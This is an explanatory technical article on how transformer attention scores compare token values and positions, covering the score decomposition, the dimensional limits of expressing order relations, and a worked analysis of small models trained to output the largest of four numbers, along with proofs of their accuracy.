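# How attention scores compare token values and positions

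## How an attention score is built from token values and positions

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numerals) and, at each position, predicts the next token. Information moves between positions only through components called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a number called the attention score for every token up to that position, and draws most heavily on the tokens with the highest scores. Each score is a product of two vectors, but some useful tasks seem to require comparing tokens by order, such as finding the largest number in a list, the next number in a sort, or the most recent mention of a name. Whether a product of vectors can do these tasks depends partly on algebra and partly on what trained models contain.

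### From tokens to attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. The model stores a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Embeddings carry no information about order. With embeddings alone, a single attention layer would give the last token the same output regardless of the order of the tokens before it. The model therefore adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

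That sum is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each position has one such vector, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output to it.

An attention head multiplies each residual-stream vector $x$ by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q$ (which determines what the position looks for), a key $k$ (which determines how it looks to others) and a value $v$ (what it passes on when another position attends to it). The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

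$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to come out large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would stall training. Some authors quote scores before the division, which matters when one compares numbers across papers.

Two steps remain. A language model must not look ahead at the tokens it has to predict, so a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Softmax then turns the row of scores into weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

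$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

Here is one row for an invented head that scores each token at half its numerical value. The query is at position 6, where the token is 4.

| Position | Token | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
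| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.080 |
| 6 (query) | 4 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.049 |
| 7 | 12 | minus infinity | 0 | 0 |

The 9 gets most of the attention, but far from all. Without the mask, the 12 would have scored 6 and received about 73% of the weight, so such a head can only identify the largest value so far.

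### What softmax keeps and what it throws away

Divide one weight in a row by another and the totals cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

The ratio of two attention weights is $e$ raised to the difference between their scores. In the table, the 9 scores exactly 1 higher than the 7, so it gets $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight. A difference of 3 gives a ratio of about 20, and a difference of 5 gives about 148. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this in small models trained to output the largest of four numbers. Each increase of 1 in a token's value added about 1.24 to its score, so a 10 got roughly 3.4 times the attention of a 9.

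A score gap that is large enough in a short context may be too small in a long one. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that with a fixed gap, the highest-scoring tokens' share of attention shrinks like $1/n$ in a context of $n$ tokens. To keep that share steady, the gap must grow with $\log n$.

The same cancellation means that adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding 10 to every score in the row above, for example, multiplies each exponential and their total by $e^{10}$, so every weight stays the same. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the learned key biases in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, have no effect on where the model attends. GPT-2 adds a bias vector $b$ to every key, which contributes the same amount,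 $q_i \cdot b$, to every score in the row.

A score of 4.5 can be interpreted only relative to the other scores in its row. Elhage and colleagues note that this also matters when reading weights, because scores for two different queries are not comparable and there is no obviously right way to put them on one scale.

Since the weights must add up to one, a head also cannot give every token a weight of zero. If a head attends to numbers above 9 and the context contains none, its weight still goes to other tokens. Elhage and colleagues observed that some heads in such cases attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so attending to it changes little.

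### The four parts of a score

Now put the two ingredients of the residual stream back into the formula. In the first layer of a model with added position embeddings, $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is the position's own vector. The query and key matrices only ever act on the score together, so one can merge them into a single query-key matrix $M = W_Q W_K^\top$. Leaving aside biases and normalisation, the product multiplies out into four terms:

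$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left( e_i M e_j^\top + e_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top \right)$$

These are, in order, the token-token, token-position, position-token and position-position parts. The first depends on the query and key tokens, and the last depends only on their positions. The middle two each combine a token with a position, so a particular query token may score higher with certain key positions, or a particular query position with certain key tokens.

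For any one query, $e_i$ and $p_i$ are fixed, so the four parts combine into two. The first and third depend only on the key token's value, and the second and fourth depend only on its position. Gross and colleagues combine them explicitly, since their models always answer from the final position. The results are a token-token term (the contribution of the key's value) and a token-position term (the contribution of its position), both in the broader sense.

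The plus sign limits this kind of head, because a position adds the same bonus whichever token stands there. The head cannot score a 3 higher for coming early and a 9 higher for coming late. The two 3s in the table above have the same embedding, so any token-token term scores them equally, and only their positions can separate them.

In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted all four parts of the score for a trained BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions. The two mixed parts looked close to uniform, though this was a visual check on one batch of sentences. Kamoda and colleagues studied the first layer of GPT-2, where the score splits into six terms. The extra two arise because GPT-2 also adds a bias to its queries, which interacts with the key's token and with its position. They deleted each term in turn and measured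 how much the attention weights changed. The two mixed terms again mattered less than the other four. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) attributes attention to neighbouring tokens mainly to the position-position part, and attention to identical tokens mainly to a content-content part.

In practice, the parts do not separate completely. GPT-2 divides each vector by the spread of its entries before the head uses it, so each part is also scaled by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Kamoda and colleagues found that this factor is nearly constant across positions except at the two ends of the context window. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position and adds nothing to the embeddings, so the four-way expansion does not apply directly to them.

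### Reading order off a table

One can compute the token-token part for every possible pair of tokens without running the model. If the rows of a matrix $E$ are the token embeddings, then $E M E^\top$ is a table with one row for each query token and one column for each key token. Elhage and colleagues call this table the query-key circuit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries. The max-of-K models of Gross and colleagues have a vocabulary of 64 numbers, so the whole table fits on a page.

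Such tables show recognisable patterns in GPT-2. In one first-layer head, Kamoda and colleagues found the highest entries along the diagonal, so a token's score is highest with repeats of itself. In another, the row for the fragment "iens" has its highest entries at "sap" and "Al", which precede it in "sapiens" and "Aliens".

When the tokens are numbers, arrange rows and columns by size and look at the shape of each row:

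- If scores climb steadily from left to right in every row, the head prefers larger numbers whatever the query.
- If they fall, it prefers smaller ones.
- If each row is low up to the diagonal, jumps just past it and then declines, the head prefers numbers slightly above the query's own.

Only the shape within a row counts. A row that sits 20 points above its neighbour may produce exactly the same attention.

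Beyond the first layer, the table no longer fully accounts for the score, because the residual stream holds far more than a token and a position. The score can still be expanded in the same way, though. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into learned features and writes each score as a sum over pairs, one feature on the query side and one on the key side, plus bias and error terms. When the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", part of the score comes from a feature for names of aunts and uncles on the earlier "Sally" token. Removing that feature from the keys of the relevant heads made the model guess generic aunt names instead.

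In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) isolate the part of the query-key space that carries a feature they chose in advance. They pair queries with keys that share the feature and with keys that don't, hold everything else constant, and subtract one average query-key product from the other. In a toy model with two known features, swapping two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the method identified several features, including the category a listed item belongs to. A researcher could in principle define numerical size as the feature in the same way.

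### Four ways to choose by order

In the earlier example, the head at position 6 can attend to 7, 3, 9, 3, 5 and its own token, 4. Four kinds of order-based selection each pick a different token from this context.

| Selection | Meaning | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | The highest value in the context | The 9 at position 3 |
| Next larger | The smallest value that exceeds the query's own | The 5 at position 5 |
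| Latest match | The last token that meets a content condition, here "is a 3" | The 3 at position 4 |
| Earliest match | The first token that meets the condition | The 3 at position 2 |

If the query changes from 4 to 6, the next larger value changes from 5 to 7, but the largest value is still 9. Sorting requires finding the next larger value, which depends on the query. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) train small models on sequences such as 8, 3, 5, a separator, and then 3, 5, 8. At the second 3 the model has to output 5, and at the second 5 it has to output 8, so each time it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one.

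The two matching selections also depend on position. The token-token term can raise the scores of both 3s above everything else in the context, but positional information has to break the tie. Language models plausibly face such ties often. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should presumably attend to the most recent one, a case that Kamath and colleagues raise but leave for future work.

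### Choosing a token and answering a question

In all four selections, a head attends to a token and copies something from it. This differs from answering "is $a$ greater than $b$?", where the output should be the same "yes" for 9 and 4 as for 5 and 4.

In a standard transformer, an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) is well suited to the second job. Each attention layer comes with one. Attention layers move information between positions, while an MLP layer works on each position separately, with no access to the others. In the original design it applies a linear map, sets every negative result to zero, and applies another linear map. The zeroing step makes comparison easy. Suppose a head has already copied $b$ to the position that holds $a$, both as plain whole numbers. Two neurons are then enough:

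$$\max(0,\, a-b) - \max(0,\, a-b-1)$$

This is 1 whenever $a$ exceeds $b$ and 0 otherwise, however large the difference. The head only supplied $b$, and it could have selected $b$ by any rule, including one unrelated to size.

A head can also attend to the larger of two numbers and copy it onward without any neuron encoding that one exceeds the other. Attention is still partly a comparison, since with just two candidates the weight on $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-(s_a - s_b)})$, a soft comparison of the two scores. If the value vectors marked which candidate was which, a later layer could recover the result from the head's output. So a correct answer to "is 9 greater than 4?" doesn't by itself show whether the model compared the numbers in its attention scores or in its MLP layers.

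## Which order relations a query-key product can express

The query and key matrices are linear, but the vectors they act on can contain almost anything. In a first layer, the embedding of 7 could contain the number's size, its square, or a separate feature for each smaller number. The order relations a head can express depend on which of these its vectors contain. Most of the steps from one case to the next are derivations from the score formula, and those that are published results are attributed by name.

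### Size alone: the largest or the smallest

Suppose the query carries only a constant and its number's size $m_q$, and each key carries only a constant and its own size $m_k$. Such a size, readable as a coordinate along one direction, is a linear magnitude representation. The most general score these can produce, with the division by $\sqrt{d}$ absorbed into the coefficients, is

$$s = a + b\,m_q + c\,m_k + d\,m_q m_k$$

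The first two terms are the same for every key in the row, so softmax ignores them. This leaves

$$s = (c + d\,m_q)\,m_k$$

For a given query $q$, the bracket $c + dq$ is a fixed number, so the score is a straight line in the key's size, with the bracket as its slope. If the slope is positive, the largest key gets the most attention. If it is negative, the smallest key does, and if it is zero, all keys get equal attention. The query controls only the sign and steepness of the slope. With $c = 3$ and $d = -0.1$, for example, a query of 20 gives a slope of 1 and a query of 50 gives a slope of −2, so queries below 30 attend most to the largest number and queries above 30 to the smallest. No setting of $c$ and $d$ makes a query of 20 attend most to 35 when the context also contains 3 and 50.

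Replacing $c + d\,m_q$ with any other function of the query still gives each row a single slope. Storing size in the keys on a compressed scale, such as a logarithm, changes how sharply the head separates two numbers, but not which one ranks first. As long as the keys lie in order along a single direction (the size direction), the head can only rank them upwards or downwards, so every number in the middle scores below one of the ends.

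This is a special case of a result that *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) takes from earlier work and extends. The result concerns the final layer of a language model, which scores every word in the vocabulary with a dot product, much as a head scores keys. If a word's vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them), no input can give that word the top score. On a line, the hull is a segment, and every point except its two endpoints is inside. The paper also gives an example with four words in two dimensions, where only 12 of the 24 possible rankings are reachable and one word can never rank first. It then tests 150 public models with hundreds of dimensions and finds such words in only 13 of them. Most of these words are rare or noisy tokens. The problem therefore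 arises mainly when there are very few dimensions.

### A reference key adds a threshold

A slope ranks keys against each other but doesn't compare any of them with the query. The term $b\,m_q$ depends on the query, but it cancels because every key's score includes it. It would not cancel if only one key's score included it.

Call that one the reference key. It has a 1 in a coordinate where all other keys have a 0, and the query puts $c\,m_q$ in that coordinate. The reference key then scores $c\,m_q$ while an ordinary key scores $c\,m_k$. If the two are alone in the context, the formula for two candidates gives the ordinary key a weight of

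$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(m_k - m_q)}}$$

This is the logistic function of $c(m_k - m_q)$. It equals one half when the numbers are equal, and a larger $c$ makes it change more sharply around that point. With $c = 0.5$ and a query of 20, a key of 19 gets 38% of the weight and a key of 35 gets 99.9%.

The head may not need a special token for this. The causal mask lets each position attend to itself, where $m_k = m_q$, so the query's own position scores exactly $c\,m_q$ without an extra coordinate.

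With more keys, the weight on the query's own position becomes a less reliable sign of whether a larger value exists. If the context holds 3, 19 and the query's own 20, the own position keeps 62% of the weight. Ten copies of 19 instead of one would cut that to 14%, although none of them is larger than 20. If 35 and 50 are added to the original context, the own position keeps almost nothing, which a later layer could use as a sign that something larger exists. But nearly all the weight goes to the 50, because the threshold affects whether attention leaves the own position and the slope still determines where it goes.

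*Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference key in a proof about which text-to-text functions transformers can compute. The proof adds a default position before the first token. When the condition is a yes-or-no property, matching keys score at least 1 and all others score below 1/2, so the proof gives the default position a score of 3/4. The heads use hard attention, an idealisation that puts all the weight on the top score, so a head attends to the default position exactly when no key matches.

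If the scores for a query rank every relevant item above every irrelevant one, some threshold separates the two groups. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, in search systems that score documents against queries by dot product, ranking all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones takes the same number of dimensions as separating them with a threshold that may differ between queries. One dimension is enough for the relation "larger than the query", because scoring keys by their size ranks the larger numbers first for every query.

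### A squared coordinate adds a peak

Now let each key also carry the square of its size. A query with $2t$ in the first coordinate and $-1$ in the second gives

$$s = 2t\,m_k - m_k^2 = t^2 - (m_k - t)^2$$

The $t^2$ term is the same for every key in a row, so the score depends only on the distance between the key and the target $t$, and it is highest when they are equal. The keys now lie on a parabola. No point on a parabola is inside the convex hull of the others, so every number can have the highest score for some query.

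Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, call this construction table lookup. They use it on positions rather than number values. A position computes an index $t$ and retrieves what is stored there. Softmax also gives some weight to the neighbours of $t$, so they bound the resulting error. If all scores are multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ of at least 1 and the head retrieves the position number itself, the error is at most $\tfrac{3}{2}e^{-\gamma}$, or about 0.01 for $\gamma = 5$. This bound holds for any context length because scores drop quickly with distance from $t$. They are lower than the score at $t$ by $\gamma$ at distance 1, $4\gamma$ at distance 2 and $9\gamma$ at distance 3, so the total weight on distant tokens stays small even when there are very many of them.

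The bound assumes that the coordinates can grow with the context length. Strobl and colleagues use the same parabola but store each position as a fraction of the length $n$, which shrinks the smallest gap from 1 to $1/n^2$. Hard attention works with any gap, but a softmax head would have to multiply its scores by about $n^2$ to compensate.

A peak finds the nearest value, which isn't always the next larger one. Take a query of 20 and set the peak at 21, the smallest whole number above it. If the keys are 19 and 35, the 19 is 2 away from the peak and the 35 is 14 away. Relative to the peak they score −4 and −196, so the head picks 19. (If the head can also attend to its own 20, that scores −1 and beats both.)

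Moving the peak does not solve the problem. A peak at 28 would favour 35 over 19, but it would wrongly favour 28 over 21. Whatever offset the head uses, it will fail on a list with a large enough gap above the query, and the width of that gap can't be known in advance. Position lookup avoids this problem because every position up to the query is occupied, so the nearest position to the target is the target itself.

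### A step code selects the next larger value

To find the next larger value, the head has to rule out everything up to the query's own number and then favour the smallest of what is left. This score does both:

$$s_{ij} = B \cdot \mathbf{1}[j > i] - \varepsilon j$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the query's and the key's numbers, not their positions, and $\mathbf{1}[j > i]$ is 1 when $j > i$ and 0 otherwise. The bonus $B$ raises the scores of all keys with numbers larger than $i$ above the rest, and the small slope $\varepsilon$ then ranks those keys from smallest to largest number.

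A dot product can compute this if the keys use a step code. Each key has one coordinate per threshold, with a 1 for every threshold below its number and a 0 for the others. For numbers from 1 to 64, with thresholds from 1 to 63, the key for 4 begins with three 1s and the key for 5 with four. The query for 20 puts $B$ in the coordinate for threshold 20, where only the keys for numbers above 20 have a 1. The query can also produce the slope without an extra coordinate by subtracting $\varepsilon$ from each of its coordinates. The key for $j$ has $j-1$ ones, so this contributes $-\varepsilon(j-1)$, which is $-\varepsilon j$ up to a row constant.

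With a query of 20, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $B = 70$, the step code succeeds where the simpler scores fail:

| Key | Slope of 1 | Parabola peaking at 21 | Step code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −324 | −3 |
| 19 | 19 | −4 | −19 |
| 35 | 35 | −196 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | −841 | 20 |
| Winner | 50 | 19 | 35 |

The bonus $B$ has to exceed $\varepsilon$ times the range of the numbers. Otherwise, the slope can subtract more from a large number's score than the bonus adds. If $B$ were 40 and the context contained only 3 and 50, the 50 would score −10 and the 3 would score −3, so the head would select a number below the query. For numbers from 1 to 64, the range is 63, so $B = 70$ is large enough.

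Separating neighbouring candidates more sharply requires larger scores throughout the row. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the scores of neighbours such as 35 and 36 differ by only 1, and the 35 gets 73% of their combined weight. Raising this share to 95% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 3, and $B$ must then exceed 189.

If no number in the context is larger than the query, no key receives the bonus and the head selects the smallest number. A reference key can prevent this. With $B = 70$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, larger numbers score at least 6 and all others at most −1, so a reference key that scores 2 has the highest score exactly when no number is larger than the query. Two equal candidates, such as two 35s, still need a positional tie-break.

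In the programming language that Strobl and colleagues use for their proofs, attention conditions may test whether two integers are equal, but not whether one is less than the other. To compare two integers, a program first brings them to the same position. A feed-forward layer then subtracts one from the other, and a table lookup checks whether the result is zero. A step code wouldn't fit, because it needs a coordinate for every threshold, and the integers grow with the length of the input while the transformer's width stays fixed.

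### How many dimensions a sharp step needs

A 64-by-64 table can represent the relation "$j$ is at least $i$", with a row for each query, a column for each key, and a 1 wherever the relation holds. The table is triangular with 1s along the diagonal, so its rows are linearly independent and its rank is 64. A head needs 64 dimensions to reproduce the table exactly, or 63 if its scores can differ from the table by a constant in each row, since softmax cancels such constants.

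An approximation might be good enough, of course. Any table can be split into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one query-side direction and one key-side direction, and a head with $r$ dimensions can hold $r$ of them. The strengths of these patterns are the table's singular values. For this table, Henzinger, Upadhyay and Upadhyay (2022), in *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, give them exactly, with a proof they credit to the mathematician Gilbert Strang:

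$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{2\sin\left(\frac{(2k-1)\pi}{4n+2}\right)}$$

They needed the formula for a data privacy problem, which was how to publish a running count without revealing any individual entry. That problem involves the same triangular table.

For $n = 64$, the first two singular values are 41.1 and 13.7, and the last is 0.5. The squares of all 64 add up to 2,080, the number of 1s in the table, and the first two contribute about 1,874, or 90%. By this measure, two dimensions are nearly enough.

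The 90% figure overstates how well the two strongest patterns capture the order relation, because much of it comes from differences between row averages, which softmax ignores. The row for query 1 is all 1s, while the row for query 64 has a single 1. After subtracting each row's average, the best two patterns hold only 76% of what is left.

They miss the part the head needs. In the table's row for 33, which a head would use to find numbers larger than 32, the exact step rises by 1 between 32 and 33. In the best two-pattern version (with row averages removed), the rise there is only 1/32, as part of a long gentle slope. With $B = 70$, the jump of 70 becomes a rise of about 2.2. Adding the $-j$ term then makes the score peak at 55 instead of 33, so in a context that contains every number from 1 to 64, this head would overshoot by 22.

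The rise grows in proportion to the number of patterns. For this row, every second pattern adds 1/32 of the full step, so 16 patterns produce a quarter of the step and only the full set produces all of it.

Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) point out in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* that most transformers use between 64 and 128 dimensions per head, even though embeddings have grown from 512 dimensions in the original transformer to 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA. A 64-dimensional head has just enough dimensions for an exact step code over 64 numbers, so a code over 1,000 numbers would have to be approximate.

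Amsel and colleagues also prove that adding heads can be a poor substitute for adding dimensions within a head. Their task is to find the closest of several vectors on a high-dimensional sphere. One head with full dimensions can do this to any accuracy, but the number of smaller heads needed for high accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions each one lacks. The task depends on closeness in every direction at once, so the result doesn't carry over directly to numbers, where two coordinates on a parabola are enough to find the nearest value. It does show that several small heads can't be assumed to match one large head.

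### Trading dimensions for range

To select the next larger value, though, a head only has to put the keys in the right order within each row, not match the table closely. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) makes the same distinction for models that rank possible facts in a knowledge graph. Reproducing a ranking usually takes far fewer dimensions than reproducing exact probabilities.

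For the next larger value, two are enough, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Let each key carry $j$ and $e^{-Cj}$, and let the score be

$$s_{ij} = -j - a_i e^{-Cj}$$

The first term gives smaller numbers higher scores. The second is a penalty that shrinks very quickly as $j$ grows. The query's coefficient $a_i$ makes this penalty large for numbers up to the query's own and negligible soon after. For numbers up to 64, $e^C = 128$ and $a_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 128^{\,i+1}$ work. The penalty is 8,192 for the number just below the query's, 64 for the query's own number, 1/2 for the number just above it and 1/256 for the one after that.

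This puts every row in the right order. Numbers larger than the query come first, in ascending order, because the penalty changes by less than 1/2 between any two of them while the first term changes by at least 1. Numbers less than or equal to the query come after them, because their penalty is at least 64 and their first term can exceed a larger number's by at most 63. With a query of 20, the keys 35 and 50 score about −35 and −50, while 19 scores −8,211.

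The key of 3 in the same row scores about $-4 \times 10^{37}$. For a query of 63 and a key of 1, the penalty is around $3 \times 10^{132}$. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in machine learning, can't exceed about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Each number added to the range multiplies the largest penalty by 128. A bigger vocabulary also requires a bigger $C$, because the penalty on the query's own number has to outweigh the whole range, so the largest penalty grows slightly faster than exponentially. The construction is mathematically correct, but no trained model could use it for more than a short range of numbers.

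Mathematicians have studied this gap between what a few dimensions can express and what they can express robustly. The sign-rank of a yes-or-no table is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can be positive for every yes and negative for every no, however close to zero they come. Göös, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant*, note that the greater-than table has sign-rank 2 and the equality table sign-rank 3, even for very large tables. A softmax head can use one dimension fewer in each case, because adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change its output. The slope for greater-than therefore needs one coordinate, and the parabola for equality needs two.

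The margin measures robustness as the smallest absolute value of any dot product when all vectors have length 1. Göös and colleagues point out that the greater-than table's margin shrinks as the table grows, despite its low sign-rank. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows that a system that must be able to select any single one of $n$ items with margin $m$ needs at least $\log n / \log(1 + 1/m)$ dimensions. For 64 items, that means at least 2 dimensions for a margin of 0.1 and at least 4 for a margin of 0.5.

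With plenty of dimensions, queries and keys can produce a sharp step without being very long. Henzinger and colleagues bound how long the vectors must be to produce the triangular table exactly. In terms of queries and keys, their bound applies to the root-mean-square query length times the longest key length. For 64 numbers, the minimum is between 1.68 and 2.25. It grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, to at most about 5.3 for a million numbers. Making the step 70 times larger multiplies these figures by 70, which leaves them far below $10^{132}$.

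A trained head could fall anywhere between these extremes, for instance by learning next-larger scores, as list-sorting models do, or by rotating curves, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does to compare two character counts. If the head has few dimensions and moderate weights, most of its mistakes should involve numbers close to the threshold or close to each other. It could reliably separate 20 from 50 but still confuse 20 with 21.

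## Attending to the largest value: the max-of-K models

Finding the largest number is the easiest of the order-based selections, since a head only needs to give each key a score that rises with the size of its number. It is also the selection that has been explained most thoroughly in a trained model. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, worked out how one of them does it, and repeated the main measurements on all the others. They then tried to prove from the weights alone that the models are accurate, which tests how much of the behaviour their explanation covers.

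### The models

Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP layer, layer normalisation or biases. Its vocabulary is the numbers from 0 to 63, with one token each. Embeddings, queries and keys all have 32 entries, and the model has 8,320 parameters. It takes four numbers as input and outputs its answer at the final position.

Each number is a separate token with its own embedding, and nothing in the input marks 31 as close to 30 or larger than 12, so the model has to learn any order among the embeddings during training. The 384,000 random training sequences covered about 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Each training run took less than an hour on one processor. Over all possible inputs, the models average 99.92% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across random seeds. Gross and colleagues used lists of four numbers because that was the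 longest length at which they could feasibly run the model on every possible list.

Such a simple model has only three routes from input to output, and each can be written as a table. The first contains the attention scores, which determine which tokens the final position draws on. The second shows how attending to each token changes each possible answer's score. Its diagonal entries are on average 21.68 higher than the other entries in their rows, so attending to 31 mostly raises the score of the answer "31". The third route carries the final token directly to the output, bypassing the attention head. Its entries average about 2.5 in size and have little effect on accuracy.

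### Reading the size direction

Gross and colleagues build the token-token table by adding the final position's vector to every query embedding and the average positional vector to every key embedding. They use the difference between each position's vector and that average to build a separate token-position table.

A singular value decomposition writes the token-token table $T$ as a sum of patterns:

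$$T_{ij} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r(i)\, v_r(j)$$

Here $u_r$ is the query side of a pattern and $v_r$ is the key side, both scaled to length 1. The pattern's singular value is $\sigma_r$. Across the 151 models, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. There are at most 32 patterns, so the first pattern accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of the squared entries.

A dominant first pattern doesn't by itself show that the head ranks numbers by size. If every row of the table repeated a single number, the table would also consist of one pattern, but softmax would give all keys equal weight. One has to check how the pattern varies across queries and across keys.

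The query-side entries are all close to 0.1243, and a perfectly flat unit vector with 64 entries would have 0.125 in each. Every query therefore ranks the keys in the same way. The key-side entries increase almost linearly with the token's value.

Gross and colleagues call this key-side pattern the size direction. It also corresponds to a direction in the 32-dimensional space of the embeddings. Since all queries rank the keys alike, one can replace them with their average $\bar q$. The score of key $j$ is then approximately

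$$s_j \approx \frac{\bar q\, M\, \bar e_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{32}}$$

where $M$ is the query-key matrix and $\bar e_j$ is the key-side embedding of number $j$. The vector $\bar q M$ is the same for every key, and the embeddings lie along it in numerical order. A plausible source of this constant query is the final position's own vector, which every query contains.

The decomposition also roughly predicts the spacing between scores. If the 64 key entries are evenly spaced around zero, their vector's length of 1 fixes the spacing between entries at about 0.0068. Multiplying this by 7,800 and 0.1243 and dividing by $\sqrt{32}$ gives a step of about 1.16 per unit of token value. The measured average is 1.236, with a standard deviation of 0.056 between seeds. This is close to the prediction, so nearly all of the pattern's strength goes into ordering the keys, and very little into adding a constant that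 softmax would ignore.

The order of the attention scores varies less from query to query than their steepness does. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the scores rise more steeply with the size of the number for some queries than for others, which shows up as faint bands across the table.

### From scores to an answer

With a step of 1.236, a number gets 3.44 times the attention of its lower neighbour, so the inputs 10, 12, 30 and 31 get the following weights:

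| Token | Score relative to 31 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25.96 | 0.000000000004 |
| 12 | −23.48 | 0.00000000005 |
| 30 | −1.24 | 0.225 |
| 31 | 0 | 0.775 |

The head clearly ignores 10 and 12, but almost a quarter of what it copies comes from the wrong number. The model still answers 31, because the output depends on which answer gets the higher total. Attending to 31 favours the answer "31" over "30" by about 21.68, and attending to 30 favours "30" over "31" by about the same amount. The lead of the correct answer is therefore

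$$21.68 \times (0.775 - 0.225) \approx 11.9$$

After the output softmax, 31 is about 150,000 times as likely as 30.

The risk of error is greater when the runner-up is repeated. With the inputs 30, 30, 30 and 31, the three 30s together get 47% of the attention, and the lead falls to about 1.5, small enough for the direct route to reverse. With a fifth input and four 30s, the 30s would get 54%, and a head with these average values would answer 30. A ratio of 3.44 can outweigh three copies of the runner-up but not four, so longer lists require either a steeper slope or tolerating some errors.

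Random inputs rarely cause this problem. Only about 6% of the possible four-number inputs contain the number just below the maximum, and only 252 of the 16.8 million contain it three times.

The copying table is also unreliable for numbers up to about 6. The diagonal entry in those rows is often not the largest, so the model can attend to the right token and still give the wrong answer. This barely lowers accuracy, because all four numbers are 6 or lower in only 2,401 inputs. At the same proportion, a training run would have contained only about 55 such sequences.

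Position has almost no effect on the attention scores in these models. The entries of the token-position table average 0.31 on the scale of the scores, about a quarter of one step. When Gross and colleagues set the whole table to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The task doesn't require a tie-breaking term, because if 31 appears twice, copying either one gives the same answer.

### What the accuracy proofs add

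For four inputs, one can prove the model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million cases, which takes about a minute, as Jason Gross told Filan (2025) in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP. For 20 inputs, the same check would take about $2^{148}$ arithmetic operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. A shorter proof has to cover many cases at once, which requires using something about how the model works.

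Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and a written argument that the bound holds whatever the weights are. The program sets every part of the model that the explanation leaves out to its worst possible value. If the explanation has missed something important, the guaranteed accuracy drops. The results for four inputs, averaged over the 151 models, are as follows:

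| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 0.999 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | The three separate routes | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Attention falls off quickly below the maximum | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank query-key | Also, a few patterns nearly reproduce the token-token table | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Quadratic query-key | The same, without multiplying out the remaining error | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |

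All of these figures describe the same models, which are right 99.92% of the time. A guarantee of 0.702 means the proof shows that at least 70.2% of answers are right but can't rule out errors in the rest.

The cubic proof relies on a head's output being a weighted average. Suppose the maximum is 31 and the final token is 10, which leaves two more positions. If the model answers correctly when both hold 12 and when both hold 30, then it also answers correctly when one holds 12 and the other holds 30. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, in the least favourable order. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points.

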